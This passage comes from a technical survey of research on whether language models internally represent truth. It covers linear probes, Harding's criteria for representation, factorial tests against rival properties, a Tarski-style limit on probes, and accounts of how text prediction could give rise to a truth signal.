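Real cases are often less clear-cut, because a probe's direction can fall short on coherence even when there is some evidence that the model uses it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tested how probe scores for a statement change when other sentences come before it. The scores responded to supporting and contradicting sentences, as they should, but they often also changed when the added text had no bearing on the statement's truth, which is a failure of coherence. Yet when the researchers shifted a premise's representation along the probe's direction, the results suggested that the model used this direction in drawing its conclusion.

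### Harding's conditions: information, use and possible error

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three conditions for saying that a model represents a property of its input, such as whether a word is a noun, and gives a test for each. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

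Information is the reduction in uncertainty about a property Z that comes from seeing the activation h:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label Z before seeing the activations h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing them. If half the statements are true, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe's expected loss, measured in bits, can't be lower than H(Z | h), so an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the label. This condition can't separate truth from a rival property with the same labels, because the activations carry equal information about both.

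To test whether a model uses the information an activation carries about a property Z, researchers change the activation so that probes for Z become less certain, while probes for other properties keep roughly the same predictions. If the model's output gets worse, the model was using that information. Keeping the other properties fixed is difficult when they are closely correlated with Z. Harding accepts that if researchers can't change either of two properties without changing the other, there may be no fact about which of them the activation represents. On this view, there might be no fact about whether a model represents truth or wide acceptance if the two nearly always went together in its training text.

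To test for misrepresentation, researchers correct the activation and check whether the output improves. In Harding's invented example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If changing the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun makes BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, then BERT had misrepresented the word. If BERT instead had no representation of this distinction, its activations would carry no information about nouns and verbs to correct.

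Philosophers disagree about whether the possibility of error should be one of the criteria. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for their purposes, because a state that tags claims as true or false could always tag one wrongly. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects the condition because it links errors in a representation too closely to failures in behavior. A driver who reads an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will keep getting lost, while a map that is right only about the highways will serve a driver who never leaves them. These examples show that researchers can't infer an error in a representation from a failure in behavior alone, but representations can still be wrong, as the highway map is about every other street.

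A representation that can be mistaken must do more than carry information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that, in the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense, a state can carry only true information.

### What is true and what the model takes to be true

Discussions of truth representations often conflate two criteria: faithfulness, which requires that a state mark what the model takes to be true, and correctness, which requires that what the model takes to be true be true. A truth probe can give a wrong answer because either one is not met.

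A faithful state must match what the model treats as true, even when the model is wrong. Suppose a model has learned from a bad atlas that Lusaka is in Zimbabwe and relies on this whenever it answers questions about the city. A faithful state would mark "Lusaka is in Zimbabwe" as true. A probe that labeled the sentence false would score higher on accuracy, but it would not be reading that state.

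Accuracy tests like Herrmann and Levinstein's largely avoid this problem because they use statements that the model almost certainly gets right. If correctness is secure, a wrong tag counts against faithfulness. On harder statements, researchers need a separate measure of what the model takes to be true. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, suggest asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and computing

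strength of belief in p = P(assent) / [P(assent) + P(dissent)]

where P(assent) is the total probability of answers such as "yes" and "indeed", and P(dissent) that of answers such as "no". If a model gives assent a probability of 0.6, dissent 0.2 and evasive replies 0.2, its strength of belief is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The measure relies on the model's answers, so it fails for a model that lies, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge. It is most useful when nothing in the prompt or the model's training gives it a reason to mislead.

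Tests with novel facts mainly measure correctness, because they show whether a model can be right about something its training data do not state. If a probe scores at chance on election results from after the knowledge cutoff, researchers learn little about faithfulness, since the model may not take either answer to be true. They learn more from calculations, because they can ask the model for the result and compare its answer with the probe's.

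Faithfulness is the main issue with controversial facts. A state that marks a disputed claim as true might reflect either the model's own judgment or what some group would say. Researchers can also test correctness if the evidence settles the claim. Otherwise, they have no truth labels and must rely on coherence, use and the model's own answers.

Counterintuitive facts test a probe's faithfulness when the model gives the right answer. If the model answers that a hammer and a feather fall together in a vacuum, but the probe scores that sentence as false, the probe is probably measuring something other than what the model represents as true. If the model gets the answer wrong, a low score may faithfully reflect that mistake.

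### The common design of the tests

Testing a probe on statements where truth and a rival property differ works only if researchers first fix the probe's weights, layer and threshold, and which side of the threshold counts as "true". Retraining the probe on the test statements would show only that some direction separates the true ones from the false ones, not that the original probe tracked truth.

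A complete test uses four groups of statements, one for each combination of truth and R. If R is common belief, let the probe's average scores be

- a for true statements that people commonly believe ("Paris is in France")
- b for true statements that they don't ("A hammer and a feather fall at the same rate in a vacuum")
- c for false statements that people commonly believe ("The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon")
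- d for false statements that they don't ("Paris is in Japan")

The effect of truth is the average difference between true and false statements when belief stays the same. The effect of the rival is the average difference between believed and unbelieved statements when truth stays the same. The interaction measures how much the effect of truth depends on belief:

truth effect = ½[(a − c) + (b − d)]

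rival effect = ½[(a − b) + (c − d)]

interaction = (a − c) − (b − d)

Ordinary datasets contain almost only the "Paris" groups, so they reveal only a − d. Adding the formulas for the two effects gives

truth effect + rival effect = a − d

A large gap on an ordinary dataset could therefore come from truth alone, common belief alone or any mixture of the two. Subtracting the rival effect from the truth effect gives b − c, the gap between the groups that ordinary datasets leave out. The five invented results in the table all have a gap of 0.8 on ordinary statements.

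| a | b | c | d | Truth effect | Rival effect | Interaction | What the scores follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | truth |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | common belief |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | a mixture of both |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | "true and commonly believed" |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.8 | "true or commonly believed" |

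The mixture in the middle row is an average, so it could mean either that every statement in groups b and c scored about 0.5 or that the probe tracked truth on the half that the model had learned and common belief on the rest. Researchers therefore need to compare individual scores with the model's own answers. They should also compute the AUROC separately for believed and unbelieved statements, since a probe that tracks truth should do well on both. The interaction is less reliable when scores are close to 0 or 1, because the sigmoid function compresses differences there, so the calculation is worth repeating on the raw sums.

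Even a result like the one in the top row rules out only common belief as an explanation. Unless the four groups are similar in topic, length and use of negation, some other difference could explain the result. Researchers have to repeat the test for each alternative explanation they consider plausible, and they can't test for explanations nobody has thought of.

A rival R needs different treatment when it is what the model takes to be true. Groups b and c then contain statements that the model gets wrong, and a faithful state should follow R. The best result for faithfulness is therefore a large rival effect and no truth effect. A probe that still followed truth on these statements might have found knowledge that the model's answers don't reveal, or it might be reading a property unrelated to what the model takes to be true.

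### Whether standards of belief apply to language models

Judging a model by what it takes to be true assumes that it can have something like beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues raise a doubt about this that applies even if models represent the world. A false belief is defective because truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs, but not every representation has to meet that standard. For example, people who imagine being the head chef of a French restaurant make no mistake if they have never worked in one.

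Pre-training adjusts a model's internal states only to help it predict text. If a simple but false picture of the world led to better predictions, the states that make up that picture would still serve their purpose. On this view, a model that has only been through pre-training has no beliefs. There is also no reason to require it to be coherent, because the text it learns to predict is full of contradictions.

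Hofweber and colleagues reply that further training can change this. Developers can reward truthful answers, connect a model to a camera or select training text because it is true. Truth then becomes part of what the internal states are for, and a demand for coherence follows. They support this with an argument by the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a model gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9 and the negation 0.4, which add up to 1.3. The Brier score, for which lower is better, adds up the squared distances from the truth values, 1 for true and 0 for false:

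| Probabilities for the sentence and its negation | Score if Paris is in France | Score if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17 | 0.81 + 0.36 = 1.17 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125 | 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125 |

The coherent pair of probabilities is closer to the truth wherever Paris is. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth whatever the facts are, so a system that aims at truth has a reason to be coherent.

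Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that this reply has a weakness, because the people who rate a model's answers can reward only what they believe to be true. Such training could just as well make human approval the standard as truth. The same ambiguity allows for the human simulator.

Herrmann and Levinstein respond differently to skepticism about beliefs in models, arguing that what a process selects for doesn't determine how the resulting system works. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so is useful. Their argument doesn't show that false states in a pre-trained model are defective, but an experiment on truth representations needs only a state that meets the definition of one, whether or not philosophers would call it a belief.

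The objection still matters for Harding's test of misrepresentation, in which a correction is an improvement only if it makes the model better at its task. If the task is to continue a flat-earther's essay, moving the model's state toward the truth could make its prediction worse. Researchers should therefore look for misrepresentation on tasks where knowing the truth helps, such as answering factual questions.

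### Tarski's theorem and sentences about the probe

Jansma, in *Truth is not a direction*, argues that no probe can be right about every sentence, however good the model and the training data are. The argument builds on the work of the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, required an adequate definition of truth to imply every equivalence of this form:

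"Snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white.

This pattern leads to a contradiction in a language that can call its own sentences true. Let s be the sentence "s is not true". The pattern then gives "s is true if, and only if, s is not true". Tarski avoided this by defining truth for one language in a second, richer language that can talk about the first.

Tarski also proved that, for formal languages of sufficient power, the difficulty is unavoidable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Tarski* (2006) explains, the proof takes any property that such a language can define and constructs a sentence equivalent to the claim that it lacks that property itself. If the property is supposed to be truth, it gives the wrong result for this sentence. Jansma applies the same idea to a probe:

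1. Fix a model, a layer, a probe and a dividing line, so that the probe's output t(x) is either "true" or "false" for every sentence x.
2. English can describe this procedure, so it contains a sentence L: "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."
3. By Tarski's pattern, L is true if, and only if, t(L) is "false".
4. Suppose that the probe is right about every sentence. Then t(L) is "true" if, and only if, L is true.
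5. Together, steps 3 and 4 imply that t(L) is "true" if, and only if, it is "false". That is impossible, so the probe must be wrong about at least one sentence.

The argument is valid, and it applies to nonlinear probes as well as linear ones. But it has little to do with directions or language models in particular, since a person who must answer yes or no can't correctly answer "Will you answer no?" either.

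The result, which Jansma calls a paradox, is milder than Tarski's. The probe is a fixed calculation, so it gives L a definite label. L is true if that label is "false" and false if the label is "true". Either way, L has an ordinary truth value and the probe has mislabeled it. A different probe could label L correctly, but it would mislabel the corresponding sentence about itself.

Replacing the two labels with scores between 0 and 1 resolves some paradoxical sentences but not others. "This sentence is not true" can have a score of 0.5, because its score x should equal 1 − x. But no score works for "This sentence has a truth score less than 0.5". A score below 0.5 would make the sentence completely true, so its score should be 1, while a score of 0.5 or more would make it false, so its score should be 0.

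Jansma also tried the attack on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B. After training on 120 sentences, the probe was 94% accurate on 36 others, but its scores for sentences like L were erratic. It correctly scored "This sentence is written in English", so self-reference alone wasn't the problem. Jansma presents this as a toy example, and the proof doesn't depend on it.

The argument doesn't affect ordinary factual claims. "Lima is in Peru" isn't about a probe's output, so a probe can be right about it without contradiction. The same goes for statements about elections, the climate and falling objects. Tarski thought that science had no essential need for languages that can describe their own truth, and Jansma still expects truth probes to be useful for understanding models and detecting misaligned behavior. The argument doesn't affect faithfulness either, because a faithful state only has to match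 what the model takes to be true about L, and the model can be wrong about L too.

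## How training on text could produce a representation of truth

Training a model to predict text doesn't reward truth as such, so it is not obvious why the model would learn to mark sentences as true or false. The main explanations start from the observation that some passages are more reliable than others, and that a model that tracks how reliable a passage has been so far can better predict how it continues. They differ on how a model detects reliability, which affects what the resulting internal state would represent.

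### The persona account

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that a model could group reliable sources into a "truthful persona". Encyclopedias, health agencies and newspapers tend to be right about many subjects and to write in similar ways. The model could recognize the persona from cues such as a formal style, and then predict accurate statements even on subjects it had not seen a given source cover. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with facts that most experts in a field agree on, so a state that tracked this persona would track expert agreement.

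Joshi and colleagues tested the idea on Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, using TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. A probe could predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful from its activations on the question alone. Its F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, was about 65%, better than guessing. But the probe can't have been detecting whether the answer was true, because Alpaca hadn't written it yet. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have detected a false assumption in the question.

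They also fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on unrelated ones. Human raters judged 58% of its answers truthful, up from 32%. But on a separate collection of misconceptions, the share rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. "No" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so part of the larger gain may come from learning to reject the question's premise. Training on false answers affected the separate collection more clearly, lowering the share of truthful answers to 31%.

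The most direct test used small models trained from scratch on equations from invented sources. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, so applying one to 3 and 2 might give 5 or 1. When some sources were usually right about every operator, a probe trained on half the operators could predict whether the model would answer truthfully on the rest. When each source was right about different operators, the results varied widely between runs. For a source that was right about three operators and had never used the fourth, the model predicted a correct answer on the fourth if the training data included a group of generally truthful sources. Without that group, it predicted a wrong answer, because the most similar source in the data was wrong about that operator. But every equation named its source, which makes the task easier than recognizing a source from ordinary text.

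### The co-occurrence account

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that a model can learn to track truth without cues from style. They hypothesize that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a writer who calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the claim about the Moon as false can give "flat" a higher probability after "the Earth is".

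To isolate this effect, they trained models on sequences of four tokens: a subject x, an attribute y, a second subject x′ and a second attribute y′. An example is "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability ρ, both attributes were correct. Otherwise, the researchers drew both at random from the full list of attributes. The only clue to whether y′ would be correct was whether y was correct.

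The benefit of using this clue follows from the loss, which for each token is the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability that the model gave it. Let the number of possible attributes, A, be large enough to ignore the chance that a random attribute happens to be correct. Suppose that a model has memorized the correct attributes but ignores whether the opening pair was true. The best it can do is give the correct y′ a probability of ρ and each other attribute (1 − ρ)/A. A model that tracks truth can give the correct attribute a probability of 1 after a true pair, and every attribute 1/A after a false one. Their average losses on y′ are

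ignoring truth: ρ · log(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) · [log(1/(1 − ρ)) + log A]

tracking truth: ρ · 0 + (1 − ρ) · log A

Subtracting one from the other leaves

H(ρ) = ρ · log(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) · log(1/(1 − ρ))

This quantity, the binary entropy of ρ, is the uncertainty about whether a sequence is true. Its unit is the bit when the logarithms are base 2.

| Share of true sequences, ρ | Bits saved on a true sequence | Bits saved on a false sequence | Average saving, H(ρ) |
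|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

Tracking truth is most useful when true and false sequences are equally common. At ρ = 0.99, the average saving is small only because false sequences are rare. If every sequence were true, tracking truth would save nothing.

#### Comparing the stored answer with the one in the text

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a model with a single layer can track truth. In a simplified version, every subject and attribute has its own direction in activation space, and the layer averages what the tokens so far contribute. After training, a subject contributes its stored attribute minus itself, and an attribute contributes the subject it belongs to minus itself. If the matching weights are equal, the opening pair contributes

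β · (stored attribute of x − y) + α · (stored subject of y − x)

For "capital of France" and "Paris", both brackets are zero. For "capital of France" and "Rome", the four remaining terms are Paris minus Rome and capital of Italy minus capital of France.

The model then divides the activation by its length, a standard step called normalization. The leftover terms make the activation longer, so the division shrinks everything else more. With α = β = 1 and no further terms, the activation at x′ has a length of 1.25 after a true pair and 1.41 after a false one. One entry encodes only the position in the sequence and is 1 in both cases. Normalization reduces it to 0.80 after a true pair and 0.71 after a false one, so a linear probe could use this entry alone to distinguish true pairs from false ones.

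Normalization also makes the model less confident after a false pair. It shrinks the stored answer for x′, and the leftover "Paris" has as much weight as that answer, so neither stands out. The model therefore uses the mismatch to adjust its next prediction, as the definition of a truth representation requires.

#### Two phases of learning

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a one-layer model in which every part could change, with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99. Within 1,000 training steps, it had memorized the attributes, and it predicted the stored attribute with near certainty even after a false pair. A linear probe began to separate true pairs from false ones only after about 7,500 steps, or roughly a million sequences. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the stored attribute after false pairs.

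The order makes sense, since a model can't compare the text with an answer it has not stored. Higher values of ρ delayed the second phase, as the smaller benefit would suggest. That phase still occurred at ρ = 0.999 but not at ρ = 1. Small models trained on pairs of English sentences went through the same phases. Each model learned only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment doesn't show that a single direction would work for different subjects.

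#### "True" means most frequent

In these experiments, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows a subject in training. If the sequences had paired "capital of Australia" with "Sydney" more often than any other city, the model would have stored "Sydney" and treated "Canberra" as a mismatch. The state marks agreement with the stored answer, and nothing in the training depends on whether that answer is correct.

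The correct attribute can be the most common one for a subject even when most sequences are false. If only 20% of the sequences were true, each wrong attribute would still follow a given subject only about 0.16% of the time, because the errors are spread over 512 possibilities. If the false sequences all gave the same wrong attribute, however, it would be more common than the correct one.

### Evidence from real text and models

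The account depends on false statements clustering in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for this clustering in MAVEN-Fact, a collection of articles in which annotators labeled whether events happened. Of the 71,274 events with a definite label, 2.1% had not happened. If one event in an article had not happened, the chance that another event in the same article had not happened was about 4.3%, roughly twice what it would be if the labels were independent.

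These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *MAVEN*, explain that the texts, which Ravfogel and colleagues call news articles, are introductions to Wikipedia articles. Nearly a third of the full collection concerns military conflicts. More importantly, the labels do not identify false claims. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *MAVEN-Fact*, asked annotators to judge only what the text said. In one of their examples, a train driver braked but "was unable to stop in time". The event "stop" is labelled as not having happened, although the sentence may be true. The figures therefore show that reports of things that did not happen cluster. It is plausible that false claims do too, but these labels can't be used to test that.

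Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B sentences about which language a person speaks. The probability of the correct language in the next sentence was less than a quarter as high after two false sentences as after true ones. This fits the hypothesis, but all the sentences were about languages, so the model may only have been continuing a pattern of wrong languages.

They also examined Pythia-6.9B, whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. Each test put a factual sentence after a series of either true or false sentences and measured whether a probe could identify which kind had come before.

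| Training step | Final sentences completed correctly | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 44% | 0.65 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

In Pythia, memory and the truth signal grew together instead of in two separate phases, perhaps because new facts keep appearing in a real model's training data. The signal built up gradually over many layers, and the researchers found no sign that normalization produced it. Their small model therefore shows that text prediction can produce a truth signal, but larger models may do it differently.

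### Scattered errors and consistent ones

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested what happens when correct and incorrect answers are equally frequent. The training text contained 5,000 math problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. In one version the errors were random, and in another they followed a consistent false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. The study measured the models' output, not their activations, so it provides evidence about which answers a model favors but not about whether it represents truth.

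The usual measure checks whether a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one incorrect solution. This favors the correct solution if the errors vary. Suppose a problem has 12 possible wrong solutions, and a model only reproduces the frequencies in its training text. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one about 0.04 on average, so the correct one wins although the model has no preference. Krestnikov instead adds up all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced:

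share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions]

A model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many kinds of error there are. The table also includes a second collection, in which each problem appears with a correct or an incorrect solution but not both. For the false rule, it uses only problems whose solutions have equal length, because shorter solutions tend to get higher probabilities.

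| Parameters | Random errors, problems solved both ways | Random errors, problems solved one way | One false rule, problems solved both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 49.3% |

At 86 million parameters, the model gave correct solutions 59.0% of the probability when they were compared with random errors. The usual measure, how often the correct solution was more probable, was 87% and would have suggested a much stronger preference. The low shares in smaller models don't mean that they preferred errors. When trained on a related collection with no errors, the smallest model gave about a third of the probability to wrong answers it had never seen.

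Correct solutions had no advantage over solutions that followed a consistent false rule, at any model size. Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters gave similar results on new problems. They preferred the correct solution in 54% to 57% of pairs when the alternative contained random errors, and in 49% to 51% when it followed a false rule. Models preferred false solutions when these outnumbered correct ones in training. When 80% of solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs.

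An earlier version of the paper attributed the advantage to compression, because a model can store one correct rule more compactly than many unrelated errors. Krestnikov has withdrawn the evidence for this. In one experiment, using two false rules instead of one raised the correct solution's win rate from 47% to 79%, but its share of the probability stayed at 48%. Another experiment made a single false rule more complex, with up to 64 constants to store, and the correct solution's share didn't rise either. Compression may still be the right explanation, but these experiments don't support it.

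The result for consistent rules has one exception. When the rule added a fixed number to the opening multiplication and left the other steps correct, the figure for correct solutions was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, so it is unclear which false rules put an error at a disadvantage.

The deciding factor seems to be whether the model can predict the error. In a further experiment, a visible digit in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, and the correct answer's share fell to between 43% and 45% in models with 418 million parameters or more. This drop doesn't show that the models preferred the error, because at 474 million parameters the correct answer still had a 65% share against the wrong answer that the digit selected. The models may just have been less sure of the arithmetic.

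### What the accounts predict for the three tests

Most of the predictions in the table are extrapolations, since these studies did not test probes on novel, controversial or counterintuitive facts. One comes from Joshi and colleagues, who predict that models will not be able to extend truthfulness to contexts for which the training data contain no truthful statements.

| Type of fact | Persona account | Co-occurrence account | Krestnikov's results |
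|---|---|---|---|
| Novel: an event after the cutoff | Chance, if true and false versions have the same style | Chance, because the model has no stored answer | No advantage for truth, because no learned rule gives the answer |
| Novel: a calculation | Chance, unless the model can work out what a reliable source would write | Above chance only if the model works out the answer before comparing | A small advantage for truth if errors in training were irregular |
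| Controversial | Agrees with sources that are usually reliable | Agrees with the answer written most often | A consistent false view competes equally at equal frequency |
| Counterintuitive | High score if reliable sources state the fact | High score if the text states the fact more often than the misconception | No advantage beyond frequency if people share the same mistaken intuition |

The predictions of the persona and co-occurrence accounts differ most clearly for a misconception that people repeat more often than they correct. The misconception should get a low score if the mark follows reliable sources, and a high score if the mark follows the most frequent answer. The hammer and the feather are a poor test because people who expect the hammer to land first rarely write that down, while textbooks state the correct answer. Both accounts therefore predict a high score for the correct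 answer.

For novel events, a result at chance would fit both accounts. A more informative test is to put the same claim, one the model can't check, after true sentences and then after false ones. On the co-occurrence account, the claim should get a higher probe score after the true sentences. That account would also explain why irrelevant text before a statement often shifts its probe score, since training that rewarded models for tracking a passage's reliability would produce such shifts.

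How well a model judges counterintuitive facts may also depend on when training stops. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested copies of the OLMo 3 models saved at many stages of training. Their prompts gave correctly labeled examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. Accuracy rose and fell from one copy to the next, although results on ordinary benchmarks were stable. Neither account predicts such swings. A probe that fails on surprising facts in one copy of a model might therefore succeed in a slightly earlier or later one.

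## Facts absent from the training data

A fair standard for a truth representation on a novel fact depends on the evidence available to the model. The table lists four cases.

| Evidence | Example | Fair requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The model can compute the answer | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | A correct score, if the model can finish the computation while reading |
| The training data contain scattered clues | The location of a code-named city, when separate documents give its distances from Rome, Oslo and Madrid | A correct score, if the clues suffice and the model combines them |
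| The prompt contains the answer | Last week's election, with a news report in the prompt | A score that agrees with the report |
| None | The same election, with no report | A score as uncertain as the model's general knowledge warrants |

The condition on computed facts matters because a probe reads an activation before the model has written anything. A model that could solve a problem by writing out the steps may not be able to solve it in the few dozen layers it has for each token.

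### Facts the model can compute

Poulis and colleagues built nine tasks that require progressively more steps. Six use facts about cities, and three use arithmetic, where the false answers differ from the correct ones by at most 10. The table shows where in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a probe trained on each task could distinguish true from false.

| Task | Example | Where truth becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
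| One fact | Paris is in France | Early layers |
| One negated fact | Paris is not in Australia | Early layers |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Early to middle layers |
| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | Early to middle layers |
| Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund | Late layers, with an AUROC of about 0.8 |
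| Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston | Late layers |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late layers |
| Two or three operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late layers, and much less clearly |

Some of these statements are more novel than others. The probes did best on additions of two numbers, which the model could have memorized. The arithmetic tasks use whole numbers from 1 to 99, so there are only 99², or 9,801, such additions, and ordinary web text probably contains most of them. Before removing divisions that leave a fraction, there are about 15 million expressions with three numbers and two operations, and about 6 billion with four numbers and three operations.

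The sentences about two cities are better evidence. A probe trained on facts about single cities classified them well, even though few of the city pairs can have appeared together in the training data. A truth probe can apparently handle a new statement if the model only has to look up two facts and combine them.

Counting was harder, and performance dropped as soon as the list had three cities. Adding a fourth and fifth made little further difference. With two cities, the model can check whether both are in the country, but with three it may have to count. A probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations therefore carried information about the longer lists, but in a direction the first probe hadn't learned. This fails Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion. Similarly, probes trained on arithmetic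 with two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

Transfer from arithmetic to facts worked much better. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with one operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three tasks with one or two city facts. When the prompt asked whether each statement was correct, the average rose to 1.00. Shared wording can't easily explain this, as with Marks and Tegmark's transfer from numbers to Spanish. But the probe may only detect whether the text matches an answer the model has retrieved.

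The choice of layer can also make a probe look better than it is. In layers 4 to 10, the probe trained on single city facts was nearly perfect on new facts of that kind but had an AUROC close to 0 on their negations. Poulis and colleagues traced this to the two directions that Bürger and colleagues had described. At layer 7, the direction that reverses for negated sentences explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, while the general truth direction explained only about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. In later layers, the general direction explained more than the other. The two-direction pattern may therefore be a stage in the model's processing, and a probe from an early layer would be a poor choice for testing novel facts.

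The failures on harder tasks are difficult to interpret because Poulis and colleagues didn't check which counts and sums the model could get right. If the model couldn't solve a problem, it had no correct judgment for the probe to detect. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, and the harder statements were also longer.

### Facts the model can infer

Some facts appear in no single training document but follow from several documents together. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned a model on documents that gave only the distances between a code-named city and known cities. Each distance places the city on a circle around a known one, and three circles are usually enough to locate it. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. This ability was unreliable, particularly in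 smaller models.

Later work suggests that such a model may not have stored a new fact about the city. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-of-Context Reasoning*, found that in many experiments of this kind, fine-tuning in effect adds one constant direction to the model's activations, which pushes the model toward a general concept whatever the input. The model might therefore answer "Paris" because fine-tuning made output related to Paris more likely for any prompt.

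Neither study applied a truth probe, but one could help distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could score "City A is in France" with it, where City A is the code name from the documents, and then score the same sentence about a City B that no document mentions. A stored fact should raise only the score for City A, while a constant push toward Paris should raise both.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

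A model can also learn a new fact from its prompt. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on simple statements about six topics, such as animals, inventors and chemical symbols. They tested the probes on Llama-3.1-8B with three datasets that put the relevant text in the prompt. SciQ and BoolQ pair a passage with a question and a right or wrong answer, and XSum pairs a news article with an accurate or inaccurate summary. The probes generally did better than chance on all three datasets, and usually improved when the prompt also listed the possible answers or gave worked examples.

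This shows that the probes work on longer and more varied text, but the passages concern real science and real events, so the model may have already known many of the answers rather than learned them from the prompt. In addition, journalists wrote the accurate summaries, which came from the original news dataset, while the inaccurate ones came from a collection of annotated machine-written summaries, so a probe that detected machine-written text would also have scored well.

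Passages about invented places would avoid both problems. One passage could say that the mayor of an invented town is a dentist, and another that the mayor is a plumber. The sentences "The mayor is a dentist" and "The mayor is a plumber" would each be true given one passage and false given the other, so their wording alone could not predict the label.

Researchers would still have to decide what "true" means for such sentences. Bao and colleagues point out that agreeing with the prompt and agreeing with the world are different standards. If a passage places Lima in Norway, "Lima is in Norway" agrees with the passage but not with the world. Researchers can tell which standard a probe follows only by using passages that contradict facts the model learned in training.

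### Facts for which the model has no evidence

When a model has no evidence either way, the right readout is uncertainty, which AUROC can't measure. Suppose that a probe scores two true and two false statements that the model can't judge. It gives 0.99 to one of each and 0.01 to the other two. Its AUROC is 0.5, exactly as if it had given all four a score of 0.5. The Brier score, averaged here over the statements, separates the two cases:

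confident guesses: (0.01² + 0.99²)/2 ≈ 0.49

0.5 for every statement: 0.5² = 0.25

An ordinary linear probe has no particular reason to score such statements at 0.5. Suppose that the activation for a statement is

h = μ + τ·t + u

Here μ is the average training activation, as before, and t is the model's own truth direction. The number τ is 1 if the model takes the statement to be true, −1 if it takes it to be false, and 0 if it has no view. Everything else that is unusual about the sentence, such as an unfamiliar name, goes into u. The sum that the probe converts into a probability is then

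w · (h − μ) = τ·(w · t) + w · u

If the model doesn't represent the statement as true or false, only w · u remains in the probe's score. That term is zero only if the probe's weights are perpendicular to u. Training the probe on familiar statements doesn't ensure this, because those statements contain few unfamiliar names. A confident score for an unfamiliar statement may therefore reflect how odd the sentence is.

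#### Invented names

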